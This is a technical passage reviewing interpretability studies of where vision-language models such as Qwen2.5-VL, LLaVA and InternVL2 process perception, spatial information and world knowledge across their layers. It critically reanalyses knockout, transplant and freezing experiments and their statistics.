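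Blanking out the object that the question was about reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy at drawing a box around it from 84.5% to 19.6%, but reduced its accuracy on the relation between the two objects only from 96.1% to 94.8%. Extending the blank area one token beyond the object's outline reduced box accuracy to 2.6% and relation accuracy to 89.7%. The paper concludes that the model identifies relations from the coarse layout of the scene and doesn't need exact boundaries.

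The model may have used traces of the blanked object in nearby tokens, since the image encoder lets patches exchange information. That would explain why the wider blank did more damage. The model could also infer much from the object that remained. If a mug stands at the right edge of the table, the plate is probably to its left. Neither would require an accurate box. The study also found that a simple classifier could recover positions from the running vectors of middle layers before relation answers emerged in later ones. Its evidence on relations comes mainly from Qwen2.5-VL, because LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 24.8% on them, no better than guessing among four options.

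Shi and colleagues found a similar contrast within CV-Bench. As they removed image tokens from more layers of Qwen2.5-VL, accuracy on counting and depth approached chance, while accuracy on distance and relations held up. They think the model answers many of the distance and relation questions from regularities in language. A model can thus score well on "spatial reasoning" through a mix of reading exact positions, reading a rough layout and answering without the picture, and each would give a different pattern of accuracy across layer knockouts.

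### Blocking attention to the picture

An attention knockout leaves the image tokens in place and blocks chosen tokens from attending to them. Attention gives each earlier token a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into weights that sum to one:

weights = softmax(q · k / √d + m)

Here q is the query of the token that is attending, k is the key of each earlier token and d is the dimension of these vectors. Normally m is zero. Setting it to minus infinity for a token makes that token's weight exactly zero, because the softmax raises e to the power of the score. The image tokens can still attend to one another, so the model keeps processing the picture even where the question and answer tokens can't attend to it.

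In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) applied this method to InternVL2-76B, then one of the best open VLMs, and asked it to describe 80 photographs. A language model compared the objects in each altered description with those in the original to measure recall (the share of original objects that survived) and precision (the share of objects in the altered description that were also in the original). The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The comparison was somewhat inconsistent, so even a description made with full access to the picture scored only about 0.8.

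Blocking access to the picture from layer 40 onwards hardly lowered the score. Descriptions still scored 0.75 to 0.81 when other tokens could access the picture only in layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of the model. All the necessary transfer of information from the picture to other tokens can therefore take place between relative depths of about 0.25 and 0.5.

In another test, Kaduri and colleagues blocked only the answer tokens from attending to the image tokens, at all layers. The score fell to 0.4, but the model still named the main objects. For a photograph of pigeons around a half-eaten bagel, it mentioned a pigeon but not the bagel. Information about the pigeon could have reached the answer tokens only through the question tokens, so the tokens for "describe the image" must have picked up a rough summary of the picture across the layers.

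Blocking the question tokens instead gave a score of zero, which the paper takes as confirmation that these tokens hold an essential summary. However, the model's replies were mostly apologies that it could not describe images, although the answer tokens still had full access to the picture. The model may need the question tokens to establish that there is a picture to describe. If so, the zero doesn't measure how much visual detail passes through them.

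The cut at layer 40 was harmless for naming objects in photographs. Similarly, removing the image tokens from the last eight layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B has no effect on POPE, but it almost destroys the model's ability to read text. The InternVL2 results therefore don't rule out that late layers read the image on other tasks. For Qwen2.5-VL, it would be wrong to say in general that late layers contribute little to reading the image.

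### Has the picture already moved into the question?

Cutting off the image tokens at a late layer can be harmless for two reasons. The later layers may not need visual information, or they may get it from other tokens that picked it up earlier. In *How Vision Becomes Language*, Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) argue for the second explanation of attention knockout results. On their account, the question tokens take in the relevant visual information in the early layers, and the late layers get it from those tokens. Layer 60 of InternVL2 could then depend heavily on what the picture shows without attending to any image token.

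Kaduri and colleagues' results support part of this. If the model can name a pigeon when its answer tokens have no access to the image, the question tokens must hold some visual evidence. But in the experiment with the cut at layer 40, the answer tokens could attend to the image directly at every layer below 40. The details in the descriptions may have reached the answer tokens that way, without ever being in the question tokens.

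Wu and colleagues tried to measure the transfer in LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, on six kinds of question about photographs. At each layer, they averaged the image tokens into one vector and the question tokens into another, and estimated how much each tells us about the answer. They divided the total information into four parts:

I = R + U_V + U_L + S

R is information that both vectors contain, U_V is information available only from the image vector, U_L only from the question vector, and S only from the two combined. In LLaVA-1.5, U_V was highest in the first two layers for every kind of question and then declined. U_L rose sharply from about layer 19 and made up 82% of the total at the last layer. Wu and colleagues interpret this as visual evidence turning into language.

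A test of this interpretation blocked the question tokens from attending to the image tokens in LLaVA-1.6. If the interpretation was right, more information would remain unique to the image tokens, S would rise, and the total would increase as the model compensated. All three predictions held for two of the six question types. For three others, the total fell slightly.

One apparent success, on questions about spatial relations, is puzzling because U_L rose from 21.5 to 23.1 bits after the block. The question tokens could no longer read the picture at any layer, so it is hard to see where they would have got extra information about the answer. The values are also strangely large, since picking one of a thousand equally likely answers takes only about 10 bits. Wu and colleagues advise caution about the absolute values, which depend on several approximations, but the rise in U_L also casts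 doubt on the direction of the changes.

Their knockout also covers all 32 layers at once, as they acknowledge, so it can't show when the transfer happens. A better test would block the question tokens only up to a certain layer, or only after it. Late cuts may be harmless because the evidence has already moved. For now, that explanation is plausible for recognizing objects, mainly because of the experiments on InternVL2 and POPE. It doesn't extend to text in Qwen2.5-VL, where much of the evidence evidently stays in the image tokens until layer 20 or later.

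### Letting image tokens skip the early layers

None of these methods shows whether the early layers need to process the image tokens before anything reads them. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, tested this by making the image tokens skip the first few layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B while the text still passed through them. The scores are averages over several benchmarks. The object-finding score measures how often the model draws a correct box around the object a phrase describes.

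| Layers that the image tokens skip | General questions | Reading text | Finding objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 |
| First 4 | 58.7 | 36.6 | 56.4 |
| First 6 | 58.0 | 36.6 | 56.0 |
| First 8 | 57.9 | 35.9 | 52.7 |
| First 10 | 57.0 | 36.0 | 52.0 |

When image tokens skip six early layers, the model's score falls by 0.7 points on general questions and rises by 2.0 on finding objects. The object-finding score drops below its original level only when the tokens skip eight layers. Fan and colleagues infer that the early layers contribute little to image tokens and may even disturb their spatial information.

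Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to image tokens having much longer vectors than text tokens, which means the early layers barely alter them. When they shrank these vectors to a hundredth of their length, the early layers changed image tokens about as much as text tokens, and the model understood pictures less well. They suggest that the projector learns to produce long vectors so that image tokens pass through the early layers almost unaltered and reach the middle layers in a form that suits them.

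Image tokens do change somewhat in the early layers of the ordinary model. Fan and colleagues compared image tokens with the embedding of every word in the vocabulary. About 2% of the tokens covering a labelled object were close to the object's name when they entered the language model, and about 10% were close to it after layer 7. In the models whose image tokens skipped the early layers, this share rose more gradually over the layers that followed, so the processing normally done early can apparently happen later.

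Fan and colleagues mark these variants as training-based, meaning that they trained the model with the bypass in place rather than adding it to an already trained model. The projector and the remaining layers could therefore adapt to the bypass. The experiment shows that a model trained this way doesn't need the early layers, but the original LLaVA-1.5 might still depend on them.

The language model needs to process the image tokens somewhere, at least for finding objects. Fan and colleagues also trained versions in which either the attention modules or the MLP modules did not update the image tokens at any layer. One change lowered the score for finding objects from 54.0 to 37.2 and the other lowered it to 50.6, while scores on general questions fell by at most 0.9 points. It is unclear which module matters more, because the large loss is listed under attention in the main results but under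 the MLP in the detailed results in the appendix. One of them must have the labels reversed.

### What remains of "perception is early"

A layer can matter for perception because training on images changed its weights, because it transforms the image tokens, or because other tokens take information from the image tokens there. Chen and colleagues claim that perception sits in the early layers without distinguishing these three explanations, although the evidence for each is different.

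The claim that perception sits in the early layers has reasonable support when it is about changes to the weights. In LLaVA, putting LLaMA's modules back into early layers harmed General VQA performance more than putting them back into late ones. The evidence is mixed for the transformation of image tokens, because LLaVA-1.5 does some of it in its first seven layers but can learn to do it later. The claim is mostly wrong about where other tokens take information from the image tokens. Qwen2.5-VL extracts an object's presence partly in its early layers, but it extracts number, position and text progressively later. InternVL2 can describe a photograph even when no other token can take information from the image tokens in the first quarter of the model.

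Fan and colleagues' bypass and Chen and colleagues' finding that early layers are important could both be right, though they seem to conflict. Chen and colleagues altered a finished model, so its later layers could not adapt to the change. Their knockouts also changed the early layers for every token, so some of the loss on General VQA may have come from disrupted processing of the question rather than the image. The bypass doesn't change the layers applied to the question tokens. Repeating the donor replacement with LLaMA's weights applied only to the image tokens would show how much of the loss comes from processing the image.

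Where perception sits also depends on what counts as perception. To answer the question about the measuring cup, Qwen2.5-VL has to recognize a cup, find its scale and read the number at the top. According to Shi and colleagues' results, the model can use the image tokens to recognize the cup before layer 10, but it gets the number from them at around layer 22, well within the third of the model that Li and colleagues associate with mathematics.

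## World knowledge and the layers it depends on

Chen and colleagues place world knowledge in the early layers alongside perception, but their only test of knowledge was General VQA, which tests both perception and recall. The same problem affects a smaller claim about the model they merged with Dart-Math. They report "reduced activation" in its early layers on General VQA and interpret this as a slight loss of world knowledge, but a slight loss of perception would look the same.

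A cleaner test is to ask a model for the same fact twice, once naming the entity and once showing a picture of it. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) gives the actor Robin Williams as an example. To answer "Who is Robin Williams's spouse?", the model only has to recall the fact. When it is shown a photograph of Williams and asked who that person's spouse is, it has to recognize him and then recall the same fact. A third question, asking who is in the photograph, tests recognition alone.

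Layer profiles for the three questions could distinguish recall from recognition. Skipping a layer that only recalls facts should harm both questions about the spouse but not the naming question, while skipping one that only recognizes people should harm both questions about the photograph. None of the studies below computed all three profiles, but each provides part of the comparison.

### Factual recall without pictures

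Nepal and colleagues repeated their layer-skipping experiment on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, without giving the models supporting documents. Removing a single layer lowered accuracy by at most 10 to 30%, and no layer stood out the way layer 23 does for mathematics in Qwen. That maximum presumably excludes the first layers, since a model without them can't write coherent text and so could hardly answer trivia questions.

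The scoring may hide some damage, because an answer counted as correct if any accepted name appeared anywhere in the response. A damaged model could mention several candidates and still be marked correct.

A flat profile doesn't show that each fact is spread over many layers. Suppose every fact sits in exactly one of Qwen's 28 layers and the facts are evenly distributed. Skipping any layer then loses 1/28, or 3.6%, of the correct answers, so the profile is perfectly flat. The largest drops on TriviaQA are well above 3.6%, so this can't fully explain the results, but averaging over 1,000 questions could still hide a good deal of localization.

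Several layers might also hold copies of the same fact, so the model can lose one without harm, or the fact may be easy to recover from the remaining layers. A short answer only has to score higher than the alternatives, so if many layers each raise the score of "Paris" a little, removing one of them rarely changes the answer.

Skipping layers in pairs would help separate these explanations. If each fact is stored in one layer, the losses from skipping two layers should add up. If a fact is stored in two layers, the model should still answer correctly when either is skipped, but not when both are. Comparing which questions the model gets wrong after each knockout would also help. Errors on different questions for different layers would suggest that the facts are stored in separate places, while errors on the same questions every time would suggest that the model could barely answer those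 questions even with all its layers in place.

### How scoring changes the apparent location

Song and colleagues conclude that knowledge and retrieval are concentrated in shallow layers. Their main evidence comes from skipping single layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B on two tests. In HellaSwag, the model has to choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Skipping an early layer lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, while skipping a middle or late layer barely changed it. In key-value retrieval, the model has to find the value that belongs to a given key. Accuracy fell by up to 80 points when one of the first few layers was skipped and was otherwise nearly perfect.

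HellaSwag tests common sense, and key-value retrieval normally involves finding an entry in a list in the prompt. Neither tests knowledge of facts about the world the way TriviaQA does.

The method of scoring is a bigger problem. Both results come from comparing the probabilities that the model gives to possible answers, a method that also made only the earliest layers look important on MMLU, where generated answers depended on later layers too. "Shallow" may therefore describe the scoring as much as the knowledge. Even mathematics loses its critical layers under probability scoring. On MathQA, a multiple-choice set of mathematical problems, the largest drop was 6 to 8 points, depending on the exact score, compared with 60 or more when the same model had to write out solutions to GSM8K. (The model may also have had fewer points to lose on MathQA.)

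Another of their experiments tests stored knowledge more directly, and its result suggests the opposite. They gave the model science questions from OpenBookQA with and without supporting evidence. The model needs to recall less when the evidence is in the prompt, so a layer that matters more without it may be involved in recall. The evidence made the model more robust to the removal of almost any layer, with the largest benefit in the middle and deeper layers. However, it also raised the intact model's accuracy, and a model that is more confident in its answers may better tolerate the loss of any layer.

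### Tracing facts about pictures

In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to locate facts inside a VLM. They used causal tracing, which is roughly the reverse of a knockout. The experimenter corrupts the input, then restores the original output of one layer at a time and checks whether the right answer returns.

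Suppose that the picture shows the Space Needle and the question is "Which city is this building located in?" The model answers "Seattle". Basu and colleagues replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal", which made "Seattle" unlikely, and then copied a layer's output from the original run into the altered one. The effect of layer i is

effect_i = P(Seattle, with layer i restored) − P(Seattle, altered question)

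In LLaVA-7B, the largest effects came from the MLPs of layers 1 to 4. In the text-only model it was built on, with the entities named, the largest effects came from layers 4 to 7. Basu and colleagues call layers 4 to 7 middle layers, but both ranges lie within the first quarter of the 32 layers. They also found that attention in layers 16 and 17 carries the information from the words "this building" to the end of the question.

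A weakness of the LLaVA result is that the experiment altered the question but not the picture. Restoring the output at the words "this building" may simply cause later layers to use the picture again. In the text-only model, the altered words are the entity's name, so restoring a layer there brings back the entity's identity. The two sets of layers may therefore have different functions.

Basu and colleagues also changed LLaVA's answers by editing one matrix in a single early MLP. On about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly, the average probability of the correct answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, and to 0.76 when they reworded the question. Editing early layers worked better than editing middle or late ones. This shows that an early MLP can hold a new association, but not that LLaVA stores its existing facts there.

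It is also unclear how much the edits depend on the picture. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by only 1.5%, but those questions don't test whether the edited model now places every pictured building in Seattle. Asking the same question about a different building would test this.

### The gap between named and pictured entities

Cohen and colleagues collected 15,395 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and brand logos. They asked each model to name the entity in each picture and kept only the entities it recognized. They then compared the model's answers to factual questions when the entity was named and when it was pictured.

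Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, ran a similar comparison on 14 VLMs. They gave the picture to the VLM and the name to the language model it was built on, where there was a separate one. Each model answered 1,000 questions about entities that the VLM had recognized. Eleven of the 14 VLMs did worse than their text-only counterparts. Some results from both studies are:

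| Model | Study | Entity named | Entity pictured |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Cohen and colleagues | 45.3% | 27.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | Cohen and colleagues | 65.6% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | Cohen and colleagues | 47.6% | 43.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | Venhoff and colleagues | 41% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Venhoff and colleagues | 30% | 28% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Venhoff and colleagues | 40% | 40% |

LLaVA-NeXT-8B, the model Chen and colleagues damaged, has a 17-point gap that could partly reflect facts LLaMA 3 forgot during fine-tuning on images, since only the text-only model was given the names. But when Cohen and colleagues asked the same VLM both questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B still lost 17.7 points, so forgetting can't explain the whole gap. Qwen2.5-VL's two-point difference is within sampling error.

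Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* They kept a question only if the model could name the object and answer correctly given both the picture and the name. They also removed questions the model could answer from an uninformative image, such as random pixels. Across seven VLMs, accuracy on the remaining questions averaged 84.7% with the name alone and 42.05% with the picture alone.

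These filters make the gap look larger than it would be on ordinary questions, because they select for correct answers with the name and against lucky guesses without it. The figures better show how often models fail to connect a picture with a fact they know. The largest gap was on handwritten digits. When models had to add a digit to another number or multiply the two, they were right 98.66% of the time if the digit was written in the question, but only 31.28% if it was in the picture, even though they could identify it.

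The gap persists in newer models. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), accuracy on encyclopedic questions dropped by about 8 to 28 points when the models had to answer from pictures, with the largest drop for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The models had trouble recognizing the pictured concepts, which probably explains part of the drop.

### How late recognition could prevent recall

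Venhoff and colleagues attribute the gap to the order of the layers. Suppose someone asks a text model which country the Perito Moreno Glacier is in. The name enters at the first layer. The early MLPs add related facts, including "Argentina", to the running vectors of the name's tokens. In the middle and late layers, attention carries the relevant fact to the last token, where the model produces its answer.

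When the input is a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier, the early layers receive visual features instead of the name. If the model needs half its layers to identify the glacier, the running vector has already passed the MLPs that associate it with Argentina, and it can't return to them because each token passes through the layers only once. The later layers then have the glacier's identity but may lack the association with the country.

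The same difficulty occurs in text. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) studied queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model must first identify the performer as John Lennon and then recall Yoko Ono. When Cohen and colleagues showed models a photograph of a person and asked for that person's spouse, parent or child, the models often named the person in the photograph instead, possibly because they had identified the person too late to use that information.

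To test this account, Venhoff and colleagues added noise to the tokens that identify the entity and estimated which modules' outputs mattered for the answer. In the text models, early modules mattered at the entity's name, and middle-to-late modules mattered at the last token. In three LLaVA-style models shown pictures, only the middle-to-late modules mattered. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both groups, as the text models did.

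This seems to contradict Basu and colleagues, who found early MLPs important in LLaVA. The results probably differ because Basu and colleagues altered the words of the question, while Venhoff and colleagues altered the image tokens. Venhoff and colleagues' experiment is the more direct test for the pictured entity itself. Given its result, the harm Chen and colleagues caused by disabling LLaVA's early layers probably did not come mainly from lost facts about pictured entities.

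Venhoff and colleagues then copied early MLP outputs from the text model, which had read the entity's name, into the LLaVA-style models. This corrected an average of 35% of the answers that only the text model had got right, compared with 16% when they inserted the outputs at random positions. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because they chose the position that most favoured the text model's answer, which was correct on these questions. The inserted outputs may also contain the fact itself, so the result shows that LLaVA can use the fact when it receives it early.

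A cleaner test of late recognition is back-patching, which copies the image tokens' vectors from later layers into earlier ones so that they pass through some layers a second time. If LLaVA fails only because it recognizes the entity too late, this second pass should restore the missing fact. Back-patching repaired only 13% of failures, no better than the random insertions. Perhaps the early layers can't use vectors from later ones, or the copied vectors did not yet contain the entity's identity. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the vectors were copied into layers 13 to 23, which are not very early.

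### Late recognition or late transfer?

The delay may come less from recognizing the entity than from passing its identity on. Cohen and colleagues replaced one picture's image tokens with another's at a chosen layer, then ran the remaining layers on the result. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, replacements up to layer 14 always made the model name the new entity, and from about layer 20 the model named the original entity more often. In two versions of LLaVA-MORE, a similar model built on Llama 3.1, this switch came at about layers 17 and 24. All three models have 32 layers. The answer therefore depends on image tokens well past the middle of the model, but we can't infer from this when those tokens first contain the entity's identity.

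Cohen and colleagues froze the image tokens so that other tokens could attend to them but no layer up to layer 20 could change them. Even with the image tokens frozen from the start, one version of LLaVA-MORE recognized almost half of the entities it normally recognized, and the other recognized more than 30%. The encoder and projector had already supplied enough information to identify these entities.

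The gap was larger in percentage points for entities that the model can identify this early, though it should be smaller if late recognition causes it. In the version with the CLIP encoder, accuracy fell from 44.2% with the name to 26.0% with the picture for early-identified entities, and from 34.7% to 19.2% for the rest. As a share of the starting score, the drop was slightly smaller for the early group (41% against 45%). The version with the SigLIP encoder showed the same pattern. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity was available early but did not reach the question tokens in time.

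The other evidence is compatible with this. Venhoff and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify which of 50 kinds of object a picture showed from the running vectors of the question tokens. This measures when the object's identity reaches those tokens. In LLaVA-style models, the classifiers did poorly until the middle-to-late layers, while in Gemma and Qwen2.5-VL they did well throughout. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) found that visual information joins the question in the lower-to-middle layers, first in general and then in more specific form, so the delay in LLaVA-style models may be particular to identifying entities.

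Writing the entity's name before answering should help in either case, since the name then enters at the first layer like any other word. Chain-of-thought prompting raised LLaVA-1.5-13B from 28% to 37%, while its text-only counterpart gained one point. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which showed no sign of the delay, rose by 15 points, from 28% to 43%. A gain from chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that a model had been unable to use its early layers.

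### Knowledge benchmarks and the missing picture

Results on benchmarks thought to test knowledge seem to point to a different conclusion. When Shi and colleagues removed the image tokens from the last 24 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 layers, the MMMU score fell only from 34.7% to 33.9%, and the ScienceQA score was almost as stable. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, removing them from the last 20 of 40 layers even raised the MMMU score by 1.8 points.

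Token dropping removes the model's access to the picture but leaves the layers' knowledge in place. If the question names everything the model needs, the model can recall the facts from the text, and the late-recognition problem does not arise. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark modelled on MMMU, inspected 60 questions that GPT-5-Mini answered correctly without the images. In some, the text already contained the decisive conditions, and in others the model could eliminate options or reconstruct the answer from the options' form. Many of the benchmark's other questions did need the picture.

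To interpret a stable score, one needs the model's accuracy with no image at all. If A is the normal accuracy, A_0 the accuracy without an image and A_k the accuracy after dropping tokens from layer k onwards, the share of the picture's contribution that survives is

(A_k − A_0) / (A − A_0)

For LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMMU, A is 34.7 and A_k is 33.9. If the model would score 25% without images, 92% of the images' contribution remains, but only 53% remains if it would score 33%. Shi and colleagues' table doesn't include a score without images, so the 0.8-point fall could mean either that LLaVA stops using the images early or that it hardly uses them at all.

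At least some ScienceQA and MMMU questions depend on information that Qwen2.5-VL-7B takes from the image in layers 10 to 15. When Shi and colleagues removed image tokens from the last 12 of the model's 28 layers, it still scored 87.2% on ScienceQA. When they extended the removal to the last 18 layers, its ScienceQA score fell to 77.3% and its MMMU score fell from 50.2% to 45.8%.

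## Moving, freezing and retraining blocks of layers

Most of the experiments so far damage a model and measure what it loses. If an ability sits in certain layers, copying those layers into a related model should transfer the ability, and training only those layers should improve it. Both tests measure gains, so they complement knockouts, which can lower a score for many reasons unrelated to the ability.

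Chen and colleagues' five-layer merge was a small test of the first kind, but they did not identify the five layers. Li and colleagues, who also profiled Qwen2.5-VL-7B by skipping layers and swapping image tokens, ran a much fuller test of this kind.

### Three scores and eight combinations

Li and colleagues used three published training recipes, OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and ReVisual-R1, which each apply supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning to a Qwen2.5-VL model. They treated the early, middle and late thirds from their layer profiles (layers 0 to 9, 10 to 18 and 19 to 27) as blocks, and built hybrids by copying each block from either the supervised or the reinforcement-trained model, with no further training. This gives eight combinations, two of which are the original models.

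They gave every model three scores:

- Vision is the share of General VQA questions that the model answers correctly with the picture but wrongly with a black image in its place.
- Vision-to-reasoning alignment is the share of Math VQA questions that it answers correctly both with the picture and with a black image plus a written description of the picture.
- Reasoning is the share of MATH500 problems, which have no picture, that it solves.

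The vision score sensibly excludes questions that a model can answer without the picture, but it can also rise because the model has become worse at guessing. Suppose a model answers 60% of all questions correctly with the picture, and 25% correctly both with and without it. Its vision score is 35%. If the 25% fell to 15% and the 60% stayed the same, the score would rise to 45%, although the model's vision had not improved.

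The alignment score has a similar problem. A model that improves at mathematics will solve more problems both from the picture and from the description, so its alignment score can rise without any change in how it connects seeing with reasoning.

### What the transplants carried over

Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning refines the middle and late blocks, and that moving these two blocks into the supervised model carries over the improvements in alignment and reasoning. The table shows how many points each hybrid gained or lost relative to the supervised model. (These are differences between the reported scores, because two of the differences printed in the paper do not match its own scores.)

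| Blocks from the reinforcement-trained model | Alignment: OpenMMReasoner | Alignment: MMR1 | Alignment: ReVisual | Reasoning: OpenMMReasoner | Reasoning: MMR1 | Reasoning: ReVisual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | +2 | +10 | 0 | −5 | +19 | +4 |
| Middle | +3 | +6 | +4 | +2 | −4 | +5 |
| Late | +3 | +4 | +2 | −5 | +4 | +3 |
| Early and middle | +8 | +4 | +2 | 0 | +4 | +3 |
| Early and late | 0 | +11 | −5 | −5 | +12 | +7 |
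| Middle and late | +4 | +5 | +3 | +3 | +1 | +4 |
| All three | +6 | +8 | +3 | 0 | +2 | +7 |

Only the transplant of the middle and late blocks raised both scores in all three recipes. But moving the early and middle blocks raised five of the six scores and left the other unchanged, with a slightly larger average gain in alignment (4.7 points against 4.0). Of the 36 changes in the six hybrid rows, 28 are gains, so a gain is the usual result whichever blocks are moved.

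The reasoning scores fit the claim poorly. In MMR1, the early block alone raised reasoning by 19 points, while the middle and late blocks together raised it by 1. In ReVisual, each transplant raised it by 4. In OpenMMReasoner, both original models scored 78, so reinforcement learning produced no reasoning gain to attribute to any block.

The early block of MMR1 cannot have transferred a 19-point gain to the hybrid either, because the model that the block came from had no such gain. The hybrid scored 79, compared with 60 for the supervised model, 62 for the reinforcement-trained model and 63 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B before either stage of training. Perhaps the hybrid finishes more of its solutions or writes its final answers in a form that can be scored. Counting unfinished and unreadable answers would test this.

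Because Li and colleagues tried every combination, it is possible to estimate the average effect of each block. For the late block, this is the mean score of the four models with the reinforcement-trained version minus the mean score of the four with the supervised version:

| Block | Alignment: OpenMMReasoner | Alignment: MMR1 | Alignment: ReVisual | Reasoning: OpenMMReasoner | Reasoning: MMR1 | Reasoning: ReVisual |
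|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | +1.5 | +4.5 | −2.3 | −2.5 | +9.0 | +2.3 |
| Middle | +4.0 | −0.5 | +3.8 | +5.0 | −8.0 | +1.3 |
| Late | 0.0 | +2.0 | −0.8 | −1.0 | 0.0 | +2.3 |

The middle block helped alignment in two of the three recipes, which gives the claim some support. The late block made almost no difference to reasoning, even though skipping its layers did the most damage to text-only mathematics in the same base model. The two late-block results are compatible because a transplant, like a donor replacement, tests only what training changed in a layer.

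Moving a block also affected vision. With the middle and late blocks from the reinforcement-trained model, the vision score fell by 5 points in OpenMMReasoner and 7 in MMR1, and rose by 2 in ReVisual.

### How many questions are behind the scores

All 81 scores in the transplant table are whole numbers, as are the 15 scores of the same three kinds in the freezing experiment below. This would be very unlikely if Li and colleagues had used the full datasets and reported one decimal place, as they did for their other benchmarks. MATH500, for example, has 500 problems, so only one in five possible scores is a whole percentage. The natural explanation is that they used 100 questions for each score. Using 50 would give only even percentages, and many of the scores are odd. They don't state a sample size, so they may instead have used all the questions and rounded the results.

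A score of 60% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4.9 points. If two models are marked differently on 20 of those questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √20 / 100, or 4.5 points, so a gain has to be about 9 points to be statistically significant.

By this standard, only four changes among the hybrids exceed the error: +10 and +11 in alignment, and +19 and +12 in reasoning. They come from two MMR1 hybrids, one with only the early block moved and one with the early and late blocks moved. Both combine a reinforcement-trained early block with a supervised middle block, the opposite of what the claim predicts. The gains of 1 to 5 points from moving the middle and late blocks are within the error. If the scores are rounded results from about 500 questions, the threshold falls to about 4 points and a few of these gains become borderline.

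The gains within each recipe are not independent, because they are all measured from the same supervised model's score, so the six gains together may be less convincing than they seem.

### Freezing a block during training

Li and colleagues then asked whether the middle and late blocks have to change for reinforcement learning to work. They repeated the training with the weights of one block frozen while the rest of the model learned. If a gain disappears, it required changes to that block; otherwise, training the other layers was enough to produce it.

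| Model | Vision | Alignment | Reasoning | MathVista | MathVision | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34 | 21 | 26 | 46.5 | 18.4 | 37.0 |
| Trained with nothing frozen | 33 | 29 | 34 | 48.1 | 14.1 | 37.8 |
| Early block frozen | 35 | 31 | 36 | 48.2 | 21.0 | 34.5 |
| Middle block frozen | 25 | 29 | 38 | 46.5 | 15.5 | 35.7 |
| Late block frozen | 30 | 27 | 34 | 47.9 | 16.8 | 35.0 |

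Freezing the late block preserved most of the gains in reasoning and alignment, although the paper reports a "pronounced drop" in both and says the improvements were eliminated. With the late block frozen, reasoning reached 34, the same as with nothing frozen and 8 points above the starting model. Alignment reached 27, keeping 6 of the 8 points gained by ordinary training. The MathVista score was 0.2 points lower than with ordinary training, and the MathVision score was higher. The model with the best reasoning score had its middle block frozen, although that block is supposed to be one of the two that matter.

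Freezing the middle block lowered the vision score by 8 points and removed the whole 1.6-point gain on MathVista, which is some evidence that this block matters for both. Freezing the early block did little harm except on MathVerse, where it gave the lowest score. However, each ability score is based on about 100 questions, so even the 8-point gain in reasoning from ordinary training is less than two standard errors if 20 answers changed. Training adds more variation, because a second run with different random choices would produce a somewhat different model, and the paper reports only one set of scores per condition.

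The freezing experiment also seems to have used a smaller model than the transplants. The model card for the starting checkpoint, *Frankenstein-IN* on Hugging Face, lists the same scores and gives Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the base. That would explain why the model starts at 26 on reasoning, while the supervised OpenMMReasoner model in the transplants scored 78. The 3-billion-parameter version has 36 layers, but the paper gives layer numbers only for a 28-layer model. If Li and colleagues kept those numbers, layers 28 to 35 were never frozen. If they divided the 36 layers into equal thirds, the late block was layers 24 to 35.

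*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) shows more directly, in text models, that a component can be necessary for an ability without being enough to transfer it. The paper identified a small set of internal features involved in arithmetic reasoning. Removing them substantially lowered mathematical accuracy, but inserting them into the model from before reinforcement learning recovered only a small part of the gain from that training. The paper suggests that reasoning depends on a computation sustained over many steps, which a fixed vector cannot supply.

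### Training adapters in the counting layers

The second test is to train only the layers that a knockout has singled out. Researchers usually do this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it:

W′ = W + B · A

The number of columns in B equals the number of rows in A, and this small number is called the rank. If W is a 3,584 by 3,584 matrix and the rank is 16, B and A together have about 115,000 trainable numbers, compared with 12.8 million in W. These additions to W are called adapters, and an experimenter can attach them to any set of layers.

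Shi and colleagues attached adapters to the layers of Qwen2.5-VL that had affected counting in their token-swapping experiment (layers 10 to 17 and 20 to 23 in the 7-billion-parameter model). They trained the adapters on questions about spatial relations and tested on the four parts of CV-Bench. They also tested on ChartQA, MMMU and POPE to see whether unrelated abilities suffered. For comparison, they trained adapters in all layers and, separately, in only the other layers.

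| Layers with adapters, 7B model | Counting | Relation | Depth | Distance | Average of the three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 | 91.2 | 87.3 | 80.5 | 73.3 |
| All | 70.9 | 91.3 | 91.1 | 88.3 | 74.3 |
| Counting layers | 72.6 | 91.4 | 91.0 | 86.8 | 75.0 |
| Other layers | 69.0 | 91.0 | 88.1 | 87.1 | 74.0 |

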